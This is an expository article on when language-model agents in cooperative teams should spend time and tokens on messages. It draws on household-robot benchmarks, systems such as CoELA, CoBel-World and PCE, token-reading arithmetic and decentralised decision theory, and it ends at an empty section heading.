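# Costly communication between language-model agents: when to speak and what to say

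## What is the problem of costly communication between agents?

Costly communication is a problem for any team whose members share a goal, see different parts of the situation, and must spend something to tell each other what they see. Here the members are agents, which are language models that observe, act and exchange messages over many steps. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how such agents communicate, divides an agent into a language model that reasons and remembers, a perception interface that turns text, images or sensor readings into prompts, and a set of actions, which can include software tool calls or robot movements. The models read and write in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token.

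An agent in a team normally sees only part of the world, and this partial observability is the main reason for agents to communicate. Two copies of one model with the same prompt and the same view would have little to tell each other, but they might have a good deal to share if they were in different rooms. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams to networks of computers, where each machine has its own local memory, none has automatic access to the whole, and they coordinate by sending messages. The agents may together hold every fact that a decision needs and still decide badly because, as *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out, the team's performance depends on what its members pass on.

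### Two robots and a medicine box

Two household robots, A and B, are looking for a medicine box. A has seen it in the kitchen, but B has not and may search the bedroom first, which would waste 10 steps. Sending a message from A to B takes 2 steps.

An agent has private information when it knows something that its partner does not and that the partner's choice depends on. The box's location is A's private information. A may also know that the hall lamp is on when B does not, but nothing B is about to do depends on the lamp, so a message about it would use 2 steps and change nothing. Whether to send the message about the box is harder to judge. If B is about to enter the bedroom, A's 2-step message saves 10 steps. If B is already on the way to the kitchen, the message uses 2 steps and gains the team nothing. A cannot tell which is true, because B's plan is private to B and asking would also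 take a message.

The designer of such a team must decide whether an agent speaks, to whom, what it says, and in what form. A could stay silent, or it could report where the box is, advise B to go to the kitchen, or announce that it will fetch the box itself. Each of these messages would affect B differently. A could send any of them as a free-form message, which is ordinary prose with no required parts, or as a structured message with one field for the object and another for the place. With only two agents, there is no choice of receiver, and in larger teams the designer often fixes the receiver in advance by deciding who reports to whom. The focus here is on whether to speak, what to say, and in what form.

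These parts of the problem affect one another. A shorter message takes less time, so an agent can justify sending one when a full paragraph would not be worth it. A failure in one part can also look like a failure in another. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* lists several reasons a team might predict badly: its messages left out something essential, no agent sent the relevant evidence, or the receiver had what it needed and misused it. Someone who looks only at the team's final answer cannot tell which of these happened.

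### Test settings in which talk takes time

In most software for running teams of agents, the only cost of a message is the tokens it uses. *Communication to Completion* (2025) observes that the mainstream frameworks rarely represent delay or the disruption of pulling a worker from one task to another. Researchers who want to study costly communication have mostly used simulated households. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two that have become standard.

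In Communicative Watch-And-Help, or C-WAH, two agents do chores such as washing dishes or preparing afternoon tea. Each chore has three to five sub-goals, such as putting a plate on the dinner table. In the simpler, symbolic version, an agent receives a list of the objects in its current room, except those inside closed cupboards. In the visual version, it receives camera images. Sending a message takes one step, as other actions do, and messages are limited to 500 characters. The score is the average number of steps the team needs, with a limit of 250, so a message that achieves nothing makes the score worse. The test set has only ten episodes, each a complete run of a task.

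In ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT), two agents have 3,000 frames of simulated time to carry ten objects, either food or items such as pens and phones, to a goal position. The score is the share they deliver, and the test set has 24 episodes. An agent can carry two objects at once, or more if it finds a container, and it must turn on the spot in 15-degree increments to see a whole room. Here too, sending a message is one of the available actions, so an agent cannot move while sending one. According to *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026), messages in both settings also arrive one step late.

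In *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to counting every message as one step, because a real robot transmits a short message much faster than it moves an object. They count time by the message's length instead. At their rate for C-WAH, 2,500 characters a second, a full 500-character message takes a fifth of a second, in episodes that average between 80 and 180 seconds depending on the method and the task. Many more messages would be worth sending at that rate than at one step each. A finding that agents talk too much or too little therefore depends on how much time each message is assumed to take.

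### CoELA and its missing effect

Zhang and colleagues also built CoELA, a system for these settings that later work uses as a baseline. It has five modules. The perception module turns camera images into a map of objects, and the memory module stores the map, the progress of the task, and past actions and dialogue. The communication module writes messages, the planning module chooses what to do next, and the execution module works out the route and the individual movements.

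CoELA decides whether to speak in two stages. At each decision, the communication module first prompts the language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, to write the best message it could send. The planning module then lists this draft alongside the available physical actions, such as exploring the current room or grasping an object, and prompts the model to reason about the options and pick one. The agent therefore sends the message only if the model picks it over a physical action. The model makes this choice without numerically estimating what the message would save or what resources it would use. The system also uses tokens to write every draft, including those it discards.

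CoELA agents performed well as a team for their time. On symbolic C-WAH, one conventional search-based planner took 111 steps on average, two took 75, and two CoELA agents took 57. Communication may not explain this result, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant drop in performance when they disabled it between the AI agents. Removing the memory module nearly doubled the number of steps.

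The messages may have helped even though the total number of steps did not change. In C-WAH, that total includes the steps agents spend on messages, so an unchanged total means that the messages saved about as much time as they used. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of talking efficiently when messages take time, which requires an agent to model its partner accurately and cope with ambiguous language. They say the models of 2023 could not do this reliably. The experiment was also small. They ran CoELA only once on each episode because of the expense, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

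Seo and colleagues later made a similar comparison with their system, PCE, using GPT-4o mini on C-WAH. Agents that could only act took 45.38 steps, and agents that asked everything they could before acting took 46.69. Agents free to choose took 42.76 steps and sent 1.70 messages per episode. Talking saved fewer than three steps, and only when the agents did it rarely.

These settings may limit how much communication helps. In the original C-WAH and TDW-MAT, a single agent can complete every sub-goal, so messages from a partner may save time but are never necessary. Cai and colleagues built a variant called HiddenCoop, in which some kinds of object take two agents to carry, and neither agent knows which kinds until one tries to pick something up. With GPT-4o mini, CoELA finished 99.3% of the ordinary C-WAH tasks within the time limit, but 84.0% of the matched tasks with such objects. On TDW-MAT,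 it dropped from 62.5% to 25.0%. Carrying objects jointly is also slower, so poor communication may not explain the whole drop. But an agent that discovers it can't lift an object alone has a kind of private information that the original tasks never produced.

The effect of communication also depends on whether the partner is human. When Zhang and colleagues had eight people work with CoELA on C-WAH, performance fell if the agent could not communicate, and the participants' trust fell from 6.3 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. But too many messages can also slow human-agent teams. In a study with twelve participants, Seo and colleagues found that teams took 72 steps with a selective agent, 76 with a silent one, and 114 with one that sent a message before every physical action. Participants complained that the constant messages interrupted their work.

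### What language models change

Researchers studied costly communication long before there were language models. According to Yan and colleagues, older symbolic systems gave agents a fixed vocabulary of message types, while systems based on machine learning trained agents to exchange compact signals. That training was extensive and usually produced a narrow format for a single task. Language-model agents can communicate without a fixed vocabulary or special training. With only a prompt, CoELA's agents wrote usable messages about dishes and cupcakes that a person could read and answer. Training remains an option, and *LLawCo* (2026) fine-tunes its agents for cooperation.

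Language-model agents ramble, which an agent limited to sending one of eight symbols cannot do. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted the tokens that GPT-4o agents wrote to each other per episode of symbolic C-WAH. CoELA's agents wrote 993 tokens and finished in 60.5 steps. Agents running CaPo, a later system built around multi-round discussion of plans, wrote 11,324 tokens, about eleven times as many, and finished in 59.9 steps, only about half a step sooner. The paper's own system, which sends a message when it detects a likely conflict or a gap in the partner's knowledge, used 314 tokens and finished in 52.3 steps.

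Stronger models still send needless messages. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave teams of coding agents a tool for messaging each other while they rebuilt programs from a working copy and its documentation. The study used three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. With minimal instructions, teams of the strongest model, Sol, wrote 13,700 characters of messages per task, and teams of the weakest, Luna, wrote 4,000. The messages did not raise any team's score, and Luna's teams lost between 4.4 and 7.1 points. Samway and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, the overlap between a message's content and what its receiver already knows or could see. The agents mostly sent progress reports to a lead agent that would receive each worker's result anyway.

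Agents can also spend time communicating instead of working. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, teams of up to five agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, divided twenty small programming jobs among themselves. They exchanged more messages than teams whose jobs were assigned in advance, and had more rounds in which agents communicated but completed nothing. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for the teams with assigned jobs. Some of this slowdown came from agents overwriting each other's files rather than from communication.

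A language model works from the text in its prompt, so if the prompt includes the conversation so far, the model processes every earlier message again each time it is called. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) attributes the token use of coordination to this repeated reading. Suppose agents take turns writing ten messages of 100 tokens each, and each agent reads all the earlier messages before writing. They write 1,000 tokens in total but read 0 + 100 + 200 + … + 900 = 4,500. With twenty messages, they write 2,000 and read 19,000, so doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the reading.

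A designer can limit how many past messages an agent keeps. Seo and colleagues' agents keep only the last three. They averaged 42.76 steps on C-WAH, compared with 49.7 when they kept four messages and 49.5 when they kept two. Since keeping fewer messages also raised the average, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from old messages distracting the model and how much from tuning or chance.

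Deciding not to speak also uses tokens. On TDW-MAT with GPT-4o mini, Seo and colleagues' system sent 3.58 messages per episode, compared with CoELA's 13.33, but used about 198,000 total tokens to CoELA's 113,000 because it reasons at length before it acts. It also delivered 87.5% of the objects, compared with CoELA's 62.5%. Whether its communication counts as efficient depends on whether efficiency is measured in messages, steps or total tokens, and studies differ in which of these they report.

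Not communicating can also hurt performance. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compares agents that communicate with agents that work alone on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visually simple games that most agents fail to solve. Both groups used the same model at maximum reasoning effort, with the same resources for each agent. Communicating agents solved 3.3 to 3.6 times as many games, and matching a communicating team took 4.3 to 6.6 times as many independent agents. However, the gain depended on a large budget. When five communicating agents split one agent's normal budget equally, they did worse than a single agent.

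## When is a message worth what it costs?

A message is worth sending when it improves the team's result by more than it costs. To apply this rule, an agent has to estimate the benefit and the cost in the same unit. The cost is harder to estimate than it looks, because a single message can use up several resources, and how much it uses of some of them depends on how long the team keeps talking afterwards.

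### What a message uses up

Robot A uses 2 steps to tell B where the medicine box is. The team loses those steps only if A had something useful to do with them, and not if A was waiting for B anyway. The team can also lose steps to delay, the time between A starting to write and B being able to act, because B keeps walking. If B turns back after one step towards the bedroom, it has lost 2 of the 10 steps that the message could have saved, one going and one returning.

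A message uses tokens when the sender writes it and again whenever a model reads it. It also takes up space in the reader's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a theoretical study of teams with a fixed budget, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) write this limit as Nm ≤ W, meaning that N messages of m tokens must fit in a window of W tokens. An agent with 8,000 tokens to spare can read forty messages of 200 tokens, or eighty of 100. The cost in money is the price of the tokens written plus the price of the tokens read. If two organisations run the agents, each may pay only its own share.

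Shortening a message saves tokens but not necessarily steps. In C-WAH, a message cut from 100 tokens to 50 still takes one step. Saving steps, however, can also save tokens. If B's model reads a 2,000-token prompt before each step, ten unnecessary steps use 20,000 tokens, far more than a sentence about a medicine box.

### How reading outgrows writing

Suppose four agents each send one 200-token message per round for ten rounds, and each agent rereads all the earlier messages before writing. They write 4 × 200 × 10 = 8,000 tokens in total. Each agent reads 800 tokens in the second round, 1,600 in the third, and 7,200 in the tenth.

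For n agents, messages of m tokens and R rounds, the team writes nmR tokens. In round r, each agent reads nm(r − 1) tokens, so the whole team reads n²m(r − 1). The sum of r − 1 over all the rounds is R(R − 1)/2, which gives

tokens read = n²m × R(R − 1)/2.

Here that is 16 × 200 × 45 = 144,000 tokens, or 18 for every token written. The count includes each agent's own earlier messages, since they are in its prompt too.

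The saving from sending fewer messages depends on which messages the team drops:

| Change | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 144,000 |
| Messages of 100 tokens | 4,000 | 72,000 |
| Two of the four agents write in each round, all four read | 4,000 | 72,000 |
| Two agents instead of four | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| Five rounds instead of ten | 4,000 | 32,000 |

Each of the four changes halves the amount the agents write. Shortening messages also halves the amount they read. Halving the number of rounds cuts reading by more than three quarters, because the agents build up a shorter history and reread it fewer times. If half the agents send nothing in each round but all of them keep reading, the team saves no more than it would by shortening its messages.

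Prompt caching lowers the price of re-reading. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. In the example, the agents read 28,800 tokens for the first time and 115,200 as repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the reading costs as much as 40,320 ordinary input tokens, 72% less than without caching. Providers usually charge more for writing than for reading. At five times the input price, the 8,000 written tokens would cost as much as 40,000 input tokens. Reading would then cost about as much as writing with caching, and 3.6 times as much without it.

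The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of several agent frameworks in which the effective price under caching was about $0.07 per million tokens, far below the nominal price. But caching doesn't free context space, so each agent still has 7,200 tokens of old messages in its window by the last round. Caching also works only while the start of the prompt stays the same. An agent that deletes or summarises old messages to save space loses the discount on everything after the change, at least for the next call.

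### Measurements of repeated text

In *AgentTaxo*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) identify duplicated tokens as a major reason why teams of language models are slow and expensive, and call the extra expense a "communication tax". They sort agents into planners, reasoners and verifiers, and find that teams often process the same reasoning again to check it. Duplication in this sense differs from redundancy, because a message can be new to its receiver when it arrives and still pass through the receiver's model nine more times.

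According to He and colleagues, the *AgentTaxo* measurements cover three frameworks: MetaGPT, whose agents work in sequence; CAMEL, whose agents work as equals; and AgentVerse, whose agents work in a hierarchy. The teams read two to three tokens for every one they wrote, compared with 18 in the worked example. But for three rounds, the formula n(R − 1)/2 gives a ratio of only 2 with two agents and 3 with three, so short exchanges in small teams would produce about what Wang, Tang and colleagues measured. Their agents' output also includes the work itself, which adds to the tokens written and so lowers the ratio.

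The ratio of tokens read to tokens written is higher on longer tasks. He and colleagues describe a study of eight leading models on 500 software-repair tasks, in which the agents read more than 150 tokens for every token they wrote. Much of that input would have been program files and test results, so the figure shows how many tokens a long history uses, whatever the source of its text. They also cite a measurement of ChatDev, a simulated software company, in which repeated code review used 59.4% of all tokens, far more than writing the code initially.

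Attempts to reduce how much agents read can use more tokens than they save. *MOC* (2026) describes a system in which agents can also receive messages from agents several links away, and a separate component compresses what they receive. It reports token counts for a densely linked team on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. When agents received messages only from their direct neighbours, they used 806,919 tokens and solved 84.1% of the problems. When messages could travel two links, they used 805,705 tokens and solved 84.8%, which is one more problem. The compression used another 836,716 tokens, so the total roughly doubled for a gain that could easily be chance.

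### The value of a message

Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, model costly communication as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com. For two agents it consists of

⟨S, A₁, A₂, Σ, C, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩,

where

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as where both robots and the box are;
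- A₁ and A₂ are the actions open to each agent;
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- R is the reward, which belongs to the team as a whole;
- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the things each agent might observe, and O gives the probability of each pair of observations;
- Σ is the alphabet of messages, and C(σ) is the cost of sending message σ;
- T is the number of steps.

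In this model, each agent acts, observes the result and then sends a message at every step. The message alphabet includes a null message, which represents silence and costs nothing. Each agent has one policy for choosing actions and another for choosing messages, and both can use only what that agent has observed and the messages it has received. A solution is the pair of policies that maximizes expected total reward minus message costs.

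Take an agent that has observed and received h. It should send σ when

V(h, σ) − V(h, silence) > C(σ),

where V is the team's expected reward before paying for the message. The left-hand side is the value of information. The sender has to average over everything it does not know, and what it most needs to know is usually what the receiver will do without the message.

For the robots, let w be A's estimate of the probability that B will try the wrong room first. The message saves B 10w steps on average and takes A 2 steps to send, so A should send it when 10w > 2, that is, when w is above 0.2. Sending gains 3 steps on average if w is 0.5 and loses 1 if w is 0.1. The threshold is well below one half because a needless message wastes only 2 steps, while keeping quiet when B is about to go wrong wastes 8 (the 10 that B loses minus the 2 that A saves).

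The calculation assumes that B understands the message and acts on it. If B does so with probability p, the message saves 10pw steps, and at p = 0.8 the threshold rises to 0.25. Liu and colleagues assume that p, or something like it, rises with the length of the message, because a longer message preserves more usable information. Suppose A can choose between a full message that takes 2 steps and works 95% of the time, and a terse one that takes 1 step and works 60% of the time. At w = 0.5, the full message saves a net 2.75 steps and the terse one 2. At w = 0.2, the full message loses 0.1 steps and the terse one saves 0.2. So the more likely B is to know already, the shorter A's message should be.

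How much can a team gain by choosing its moments? Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem*, computed the answer for a small case. Two agents each guard a system that comes under attack with probability 0.3 at each step, and each agent sees only its own system. Defending stops an attack with probability 0.6. The team pays 20 for each step in which either system is under attack, and 150 whenever both agents defend at once, so the agents need to take turns. Before acting, either agent can start an exchange in which both learn the state of both systems. The expected total costs, which count later costs for less, were:

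| Price of an exchange | Best strategy | Never communicate | Always communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

At a price of 2, constant communication is worse than none, and selective communication beats both. In the table, each increase of 1 in the price, up to a price of 4, adds about 2.6 to the cost of the best strategy and 10.3 to the cost of always communicating, so the best strategy uses about a quarter as many exchanges. Excluding communication, the best strategy costs about 105.86, the same as constant communication when it is free, so the other three quarters of the exchanges do not improve coordination. At a price of 8, even the useful quarter costs more than it saves, and the best strategy is not to communicate.

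### Looking one message ahead

To apply the rule exactly, A would have to consider everything that it and B might say later. Under a myopic rule, an agent ignores later chances to speak. Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, test such a rule on a meeting problem. Two agents on a ten-by-ten grid try to reach the same square as soon as possible. Each knows only its own position, and each attempt to move succeeds with a fixed probability. The agents first head for a point halfway between them. If one falls behind because its moves fail, a meeting point nearer to it would be better, but neither agent knows this until they exchange positions. After an exchange, they choose a new halfway point.

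For each starting distance, the agents compute the expected cost of walking to the meeting point without ever communicating. They compare it with the expected cost of walking for t steps, exchanging positions once, and then walking to the new meeting point without communicating again. From this they build a table that lists the time of the next exchange for each distance. After an exchange, the agents reset the clock and look up when to communicate next, so they may communicate repeatedly even though every entry in the table assumes a single exchange.

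An agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each step. When moves succeed 40% of the time and the agents are 5 squares apart, they should exchange positions at time 2 if the penalty for an exchange is 0.1, at time 4 if it is 1, and at time 9 if it is 10. When they are 12 squares apart, the times are 3, 7 and 16. The agents wait longer when the penalty for an exchange is higher. They also wait longer when they are farther apart, because they still have plenty of time to correct the meeting point.

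Goldman and Zilberstein then simulated 1,000 meetings for each setting. When moves succeeded only 20% of the time, a team that exchanged positions at every step for free needed 31.4 exchanges and had a total cost of 62.9. At a price of 0.1, the myopic team used 21.1 exchanges and had a total cost of 63.8. At a price of 1, it used 6.7 exchanges for the same total cost, and at a price of 10, it used 0.4 and the total cost rose to 68.9. At a price of 1, the myopic team therefore used nearly four fifths fewer exchanges than the team that communicated for free, and its reported cost was less than 2% higher.

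These totals seem to leave out the price of the messages. If the 63.8 included 6.7 for messages, the walking would have cost 57.1, less than it cost the team that communicated constantly. Goldman and Zilberstein also give a cost of 104.9 for a team that never communicates, which probably exaggerates the value of messages. They calculated that figure with a formula, whereas in their simulations another team that sent no messages on average, at a price of 10, had a cost of only 69.3. The formula and the simulations probably assume different starting distances. The reduction in the number of exchanges is more reliable than these cost comparisons.

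The other team followed a simpler rule: an agent starts an exchange when it comes within a set distance of the meeting point. This rule beat the myopic one when message costs were high and moves were reliable. With a message cost of 10 and an 80% success rate, its total cost was 21.1, against 22.2 for the myopic rule. The myopic rule did better when message costs were low. With a message cost of 0.1 and a 40% success rate, its total cost was 37.3, against 38.2 for the simpler rule. The comparison gives the simpler rule an advantage, because Goldman and Zilberstein tried several distances and picked the best, while the myopic rule needs no tuning.

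An agent that compares speaking now only with never speaking can speak too soon, because it ignores later chances to speak. Suppose w is 0.3 and A can see which way B turns. Sending the message now gains 10 × 0.3 − 2 = 1 step on average. If A waits one step, it can send the message only if B turns the wrong way. The message then saves 8 steps instead of 10, but A sends it only 30% of the time, so waiting gains 0.3 × (8 − 2) = 1.8 steps on average.

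Valuing messages one at a time can also make an agent stay silent when it should speak. Suppose the box is in a locked cupboard, and A knows which cupboard it is and where the key is. If each fact takes a separate message and neither helps B without the other, A will judge that neither is worth sending, even though together they might save far more than they cost.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

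An exact policy must specify what an agent does after every sequence of observations it might make. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, there are about 4.3 billion possible policies for five steps. For ten steps, the number of policies has 309 digits. These counts are for one agent, before adding any messages, and that agent's best policy depends on the other agent's policy.

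The general problem is NEXP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein note that solving such problems is believed to take doubly exponential time. Communication does not make the worst case easier, because messages may cost so much that the agents never use them, which leaves the original problem. If messages are free and reveal everything, the team can plan as a single agent, which is tractable, so the difficulty comes from having to decide whether a message is worth its cost.

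Goldman and Zilberstein prove that the problem becomes NP-complete when neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other sees, and when their observations together reveal the whole state. This is much easier than the unrestricted problem, but no known method solves every case efficiently. Sudhakara and colleagues exploit a similar structure by imagining a coordinator who knows only what both agents know. The coordinator gives each agent a complete list of the private states in which it should communicate. An agent with two possible states, as in their example, has four possible lists, and one with ten states has 1,024. A robot in a furnished house has many more than a hundred states, and even a hundred states allow about 10³⁰ lists.

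### What a receiver can infer from silence

A receiver that knows when its partner would speak also learns something when the partner doesn't. Suppose B thinks the medicine box is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the bedroom. A is searching the kitchen, would find the box there 80% of the time, and always reports a find. If A has had time to finish and B has heard nothing, the probability that the box is in the kitchen is

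(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

B should now search the bedroom, and A has used no steps to bring this about. If A used 2 steps to report that it had found nothing, B's estimate would stay at 0.17, so the report would be redundant even though B had never received it before.

The strategies that Sudhakara and colleagues compute depend on inference from silence. After each step without an exchange, each agent rules out every state in which its partner's strategy called for communicating. The two strategies have to be chosen together, because changing when one agent speaks also changes what the other should conclude from its silence.

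The inference from silence is weaker if messages can get lost, a possibility Sudhakara and colleagues also allow for. If a quarter of A's messages fail to arrive, B would hear nothing 40% of the time when the box is in the kitchen, and its estimate after a silence would be 0.29 instead of 0.17. The inference fails if B does not know A's rule. A CoELA agent follows no fixed rule, so its partner cannot tell whether it was silent because it found nothing, found something but judged the news unimportant, or was busy. A designer can fix this easily by giving every agent the same simple rule, such as always reporting a find, and telling them all that the others follow it.

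### Where language models depart from the theory

The theory assumes that the agents know P, O and R, and so can compute V. A language-model agent normally knows none of the three. Robot A would have to estimate w from its model's guess about B, and the 10 steps from its guess about the house. There is little reason to expect these guesses to be precise. In the software-repair study that He and colleagues describe, leading models also tried to predict how many tokens they would use on a task. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the true number, so they accounted for no more than about 15% of the variation, and they were systematically too low. Token use on a whole programming task is much harder to predict than the length of one message, but these models were predicting their own behaviour, while the value of a message depends on another agent's.

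The theory usually gives each message a fixed cost, but a message between language models costs more the earlier it is sent, because agents re-read it in every later round. In the example with four agents and ten rounds, all four read a 200-token message from the first round in each of the nine later rounds, which takes 4 × 200 × 9 = 7,200 tokens. They read a message of the same length from the ninth round only once each, which takes 800 tokens. An agent that counts only the tokens it writes will underestimate the cost of both messages. Early messages are often the most useful, so their higher cost doesn't mean that agents should wait. The theory can in principle account for the effect of timing, since Sudhakara and colleagues show that their method can handle costs that vary with the state.

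Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the agents' observations together reveal the whole state and all messages cost the same, an agent that speaks has no better message than its full latest observation. They point out that this result fails when shorter messages cost less. An agent might then do better to send only one of its two coordinates, or just its distance from an agreed place.

According to *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026), the Dec-POMDP-Com also generally assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors. In C-WAH, messages arrive one step late. If B loses 2 steps before it can read A's message, the message saves 8w instead of 10w, and A's threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25. Al-Husseini and colleagues offer a more general model in which the chance to communicate can depend on where the agents are and what they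 do, as when someone is jamming signals in one area. Their planning method is exact, but it still requires all the probabilities in advance.

A more serious problem is that information can do harm. In the theory, an extra message that carries no penalty for sending can never make a team with the best policies worse off, because the receiver could always ignore it. A language model cannot reliably ignore what is in its prompt. *The Interaction Tax* describes teams of different models that read each other's work. On open-ended tasks, the first round of interaction made the solutions worse 57% of the time, because the agents settled on one answer instead of exploring several. Letting them work independently first reduced the damage. But on tasks with clear rules, such as choosing items to fit in a knapsack, criticism from other agents raised the success rate from 0% to between 47% and 73%.

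The 57% is not far above half, and these agents were sharing attempted solutions, which is different from telling a partner where a box is. But the result means that V(h, σ) − V(h, silence) can be negative for a language model even before subtracting the message's cost. An agent that sends a message because it "might help" and tokens are cheap is assuming, without any guarantee, that the message won't make things worse.

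The threshold is still useful because an agent seldom needs an exact value for w. Robot A should send its message whether w is 0.3 or 0.9, so it only has to decide whether w is above or below 0.2. If B has just announced that it is going to the kitchen, w is close to zero. If B has never been near the kitchen and there are four other rooms to search, w is probably well above one half. Precision matters only near the threshold, where the choice makes little difference. For example, if w is really 0.25 and A stays silent, the team loses half a step on average. The serious losses come from large errors in w, which A can make by failing to notice that B has already seen the box, or by assuming that B knows something because A does.

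## How do current systems decide whether to speak?

Systems built on language models rarely calculate what a message is worth, because their agents lack the probabilities needed to do so. Their gates, the components that allow or block each message, rely on something easier to judge. A gate may check for a disagreement between two agents' beliefs, have a model score the message, or check whether the agent can manage alone. The cleanest way to test a gate is to change only the gate, but few published experiments do this.

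### Speaking when beliefs diverge

Robot A's message about the medicine box is useful only if B doesn't already know where the box is. CoBel-World, which Wang and colleagues compared with CoELA and CaPo, therefore has each agent keep one list of its own beliefs and another of what it thinks its partner believes. Before the task starts, the two agents agree on which kinds of fact to track, such as which room an object is in, who is holding it, and how much of each room they have explored. If A has seen the box but hasn't mentioned it, the box's location appears only in A's list of its own beliefs.

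An agent decides whether to speak in four steps:

1. The model updates both lists from what the agent has seen and the messages it has received.
2. It plans the agent's next actions and predicts three plans that the partner might follow.
3. It checks whether the plans conflict, for example because both agents mean to explore the same room, and whether the differences between the lists could cause trouble.
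4. If it expects "heavy miscoordination", it sends the partner the missing facts and the agent's own plan. Otherwise the agent acts without speaking.

The prompt includes an instruction to tolerate minor differences but not the number of steps a message takes. The model has to decide what counts as heavy, and nothing in the prompt would make it more reluctant to speak if a message took 20 steps instead of 2. The agent also updates its list of the partner's beliefs only from their dialogue. If B walks into the kitchen and sees the box without saying so, A's list won't include B's new knowledge, and A may send a message that B doesn't need.

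Even so, CoBel-World did better than CoELA on TDW-MAT, the object-carrying task. With GPT-4o, CoBel-World's agents delivered 85.1% of the objects and wrote 901 tokens of messages per episode, while CoELA's delivered 80.7% and wrote 2,512. With DeepSeek V3.2, CoBel-World's agents delivered 79.7% and wrote 641 tokens, while CoELA's delivered 62.9% and wrote 3,000. But these token counts cover only the messages, not the five prompts about beliefs and plans that CoBel-World's model answers before it writes one.

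The gate's contribution is unclear. On symbolic C-WAH with GPT-4o, the full system took 52 steps, and a version that kept its beliefs in ordinary prose took 55. When Wang and colleagues removed the belief updates, the predictions and the check for conflicts together, the team took 68 steps. An agent that can predict its partner's plan can avoid the partner's room without communicating, so much of the 16-step difference may be unrelated to messages. A version that kept the beliefs and predictions but always sent a message would have separated the gate's effect from that of the beliefs and predictions.

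The gate also depends on the lists being accurate. In one logged failure, an agent called Alice wrote that she had explored part of the office and would carry objects to the bed. Her partner's model wrongly recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office. An error of this kind can make an agent silent when it should speak. If A wrongly records that B knows where the box is, the lists match and the gate blocks the message B needs.

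### Scoring a message against other actions

PCE, the system by Seo and colleagues whose agents sent fewer than two messages per episode on C-WAH, comes closest to the value-of-information rule. It uses the same language model as a Planner, a Composer and an Evaluator. The Planner reasons about what to do next. The Composer picks out the assumptions in that reasoning, such as "the living room contains the cupcake", and arranges them in a tree that branches on whether each is true. Each path through the tree is a scenario and ends in one action. For example, the agent should explore the living room if the cupcake is there, and ask its partner if the cupcake isn't there but the partner may have seen it.

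The Evaluator then scores every path:

U = L × G − λC,

where L is the likelihood of the scenario, G is how much the action would advance the goal if the scenario holds, and C is the action's cost. For a physical action, the cost depends on the distance to walk, and for a message it depends on the length. The model estimates L and G on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so it sends a message only when the message beats everything else it could do with the time.

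Scoring each path separately can undervalue a message. Suppose the tree has three paths with likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Searching the kitchen suits the first path, and asking the partner suits the other two. If each action has a gain of 0.8 where it fits and the costs are equal, then before costs, searching scores 0.32 and asking scores 0.24 on each of its two paths. The Evaluator therefore selects searching, even though asking would help in 60% of cases, for an expected gain of 0.48. Adding the pre-cost scores of paths that end in the same action, then subtracting the action's cost once, would correct this.

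Seo and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-4o mini on C-WAH:

| Version | Steps | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 42.76 | 1.70 |
| No Evaluator | 47.34 | 1.20 |
| No Composer | 46.82 | 0.26 |
| Planner only | 46.69 | 2.39 |

Agents with the Evaluator finished about 4.6 steps sooner than agents without it, even though they sent slightly more messages, so the Evaluator didn't help by keeping agents quiet. It may have improved the timing of messages, but it also chooses among physical actions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The Planner alone used 40% fewer tokens than the full system.

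Four experts rated the same scenarios from 1 to 5, and the Evaluator's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.91 for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost. Seo and colleagues describe this as strong alignment, but if the experts used all five ratings equally often, an evaluator that always answered 3 would be off by only 1.2 on average. The estimate of gain, which matters most for deciding whether a message is worthwhile, may be little better than always answering 3.

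Performance also depends on λ, the weight on cost. The full system in the table uses a weight of 1. With 1.5 the team took 45.4 steps, and with 0.5 it took 58.7, which is much worse than having no Evaluator. Since these tests used the same benchmark as the main results, part of PCE's advantage may come from a weight that happens to suit C-WAH. A designer would have to find a new weight for another task.

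### Sending only confident claims

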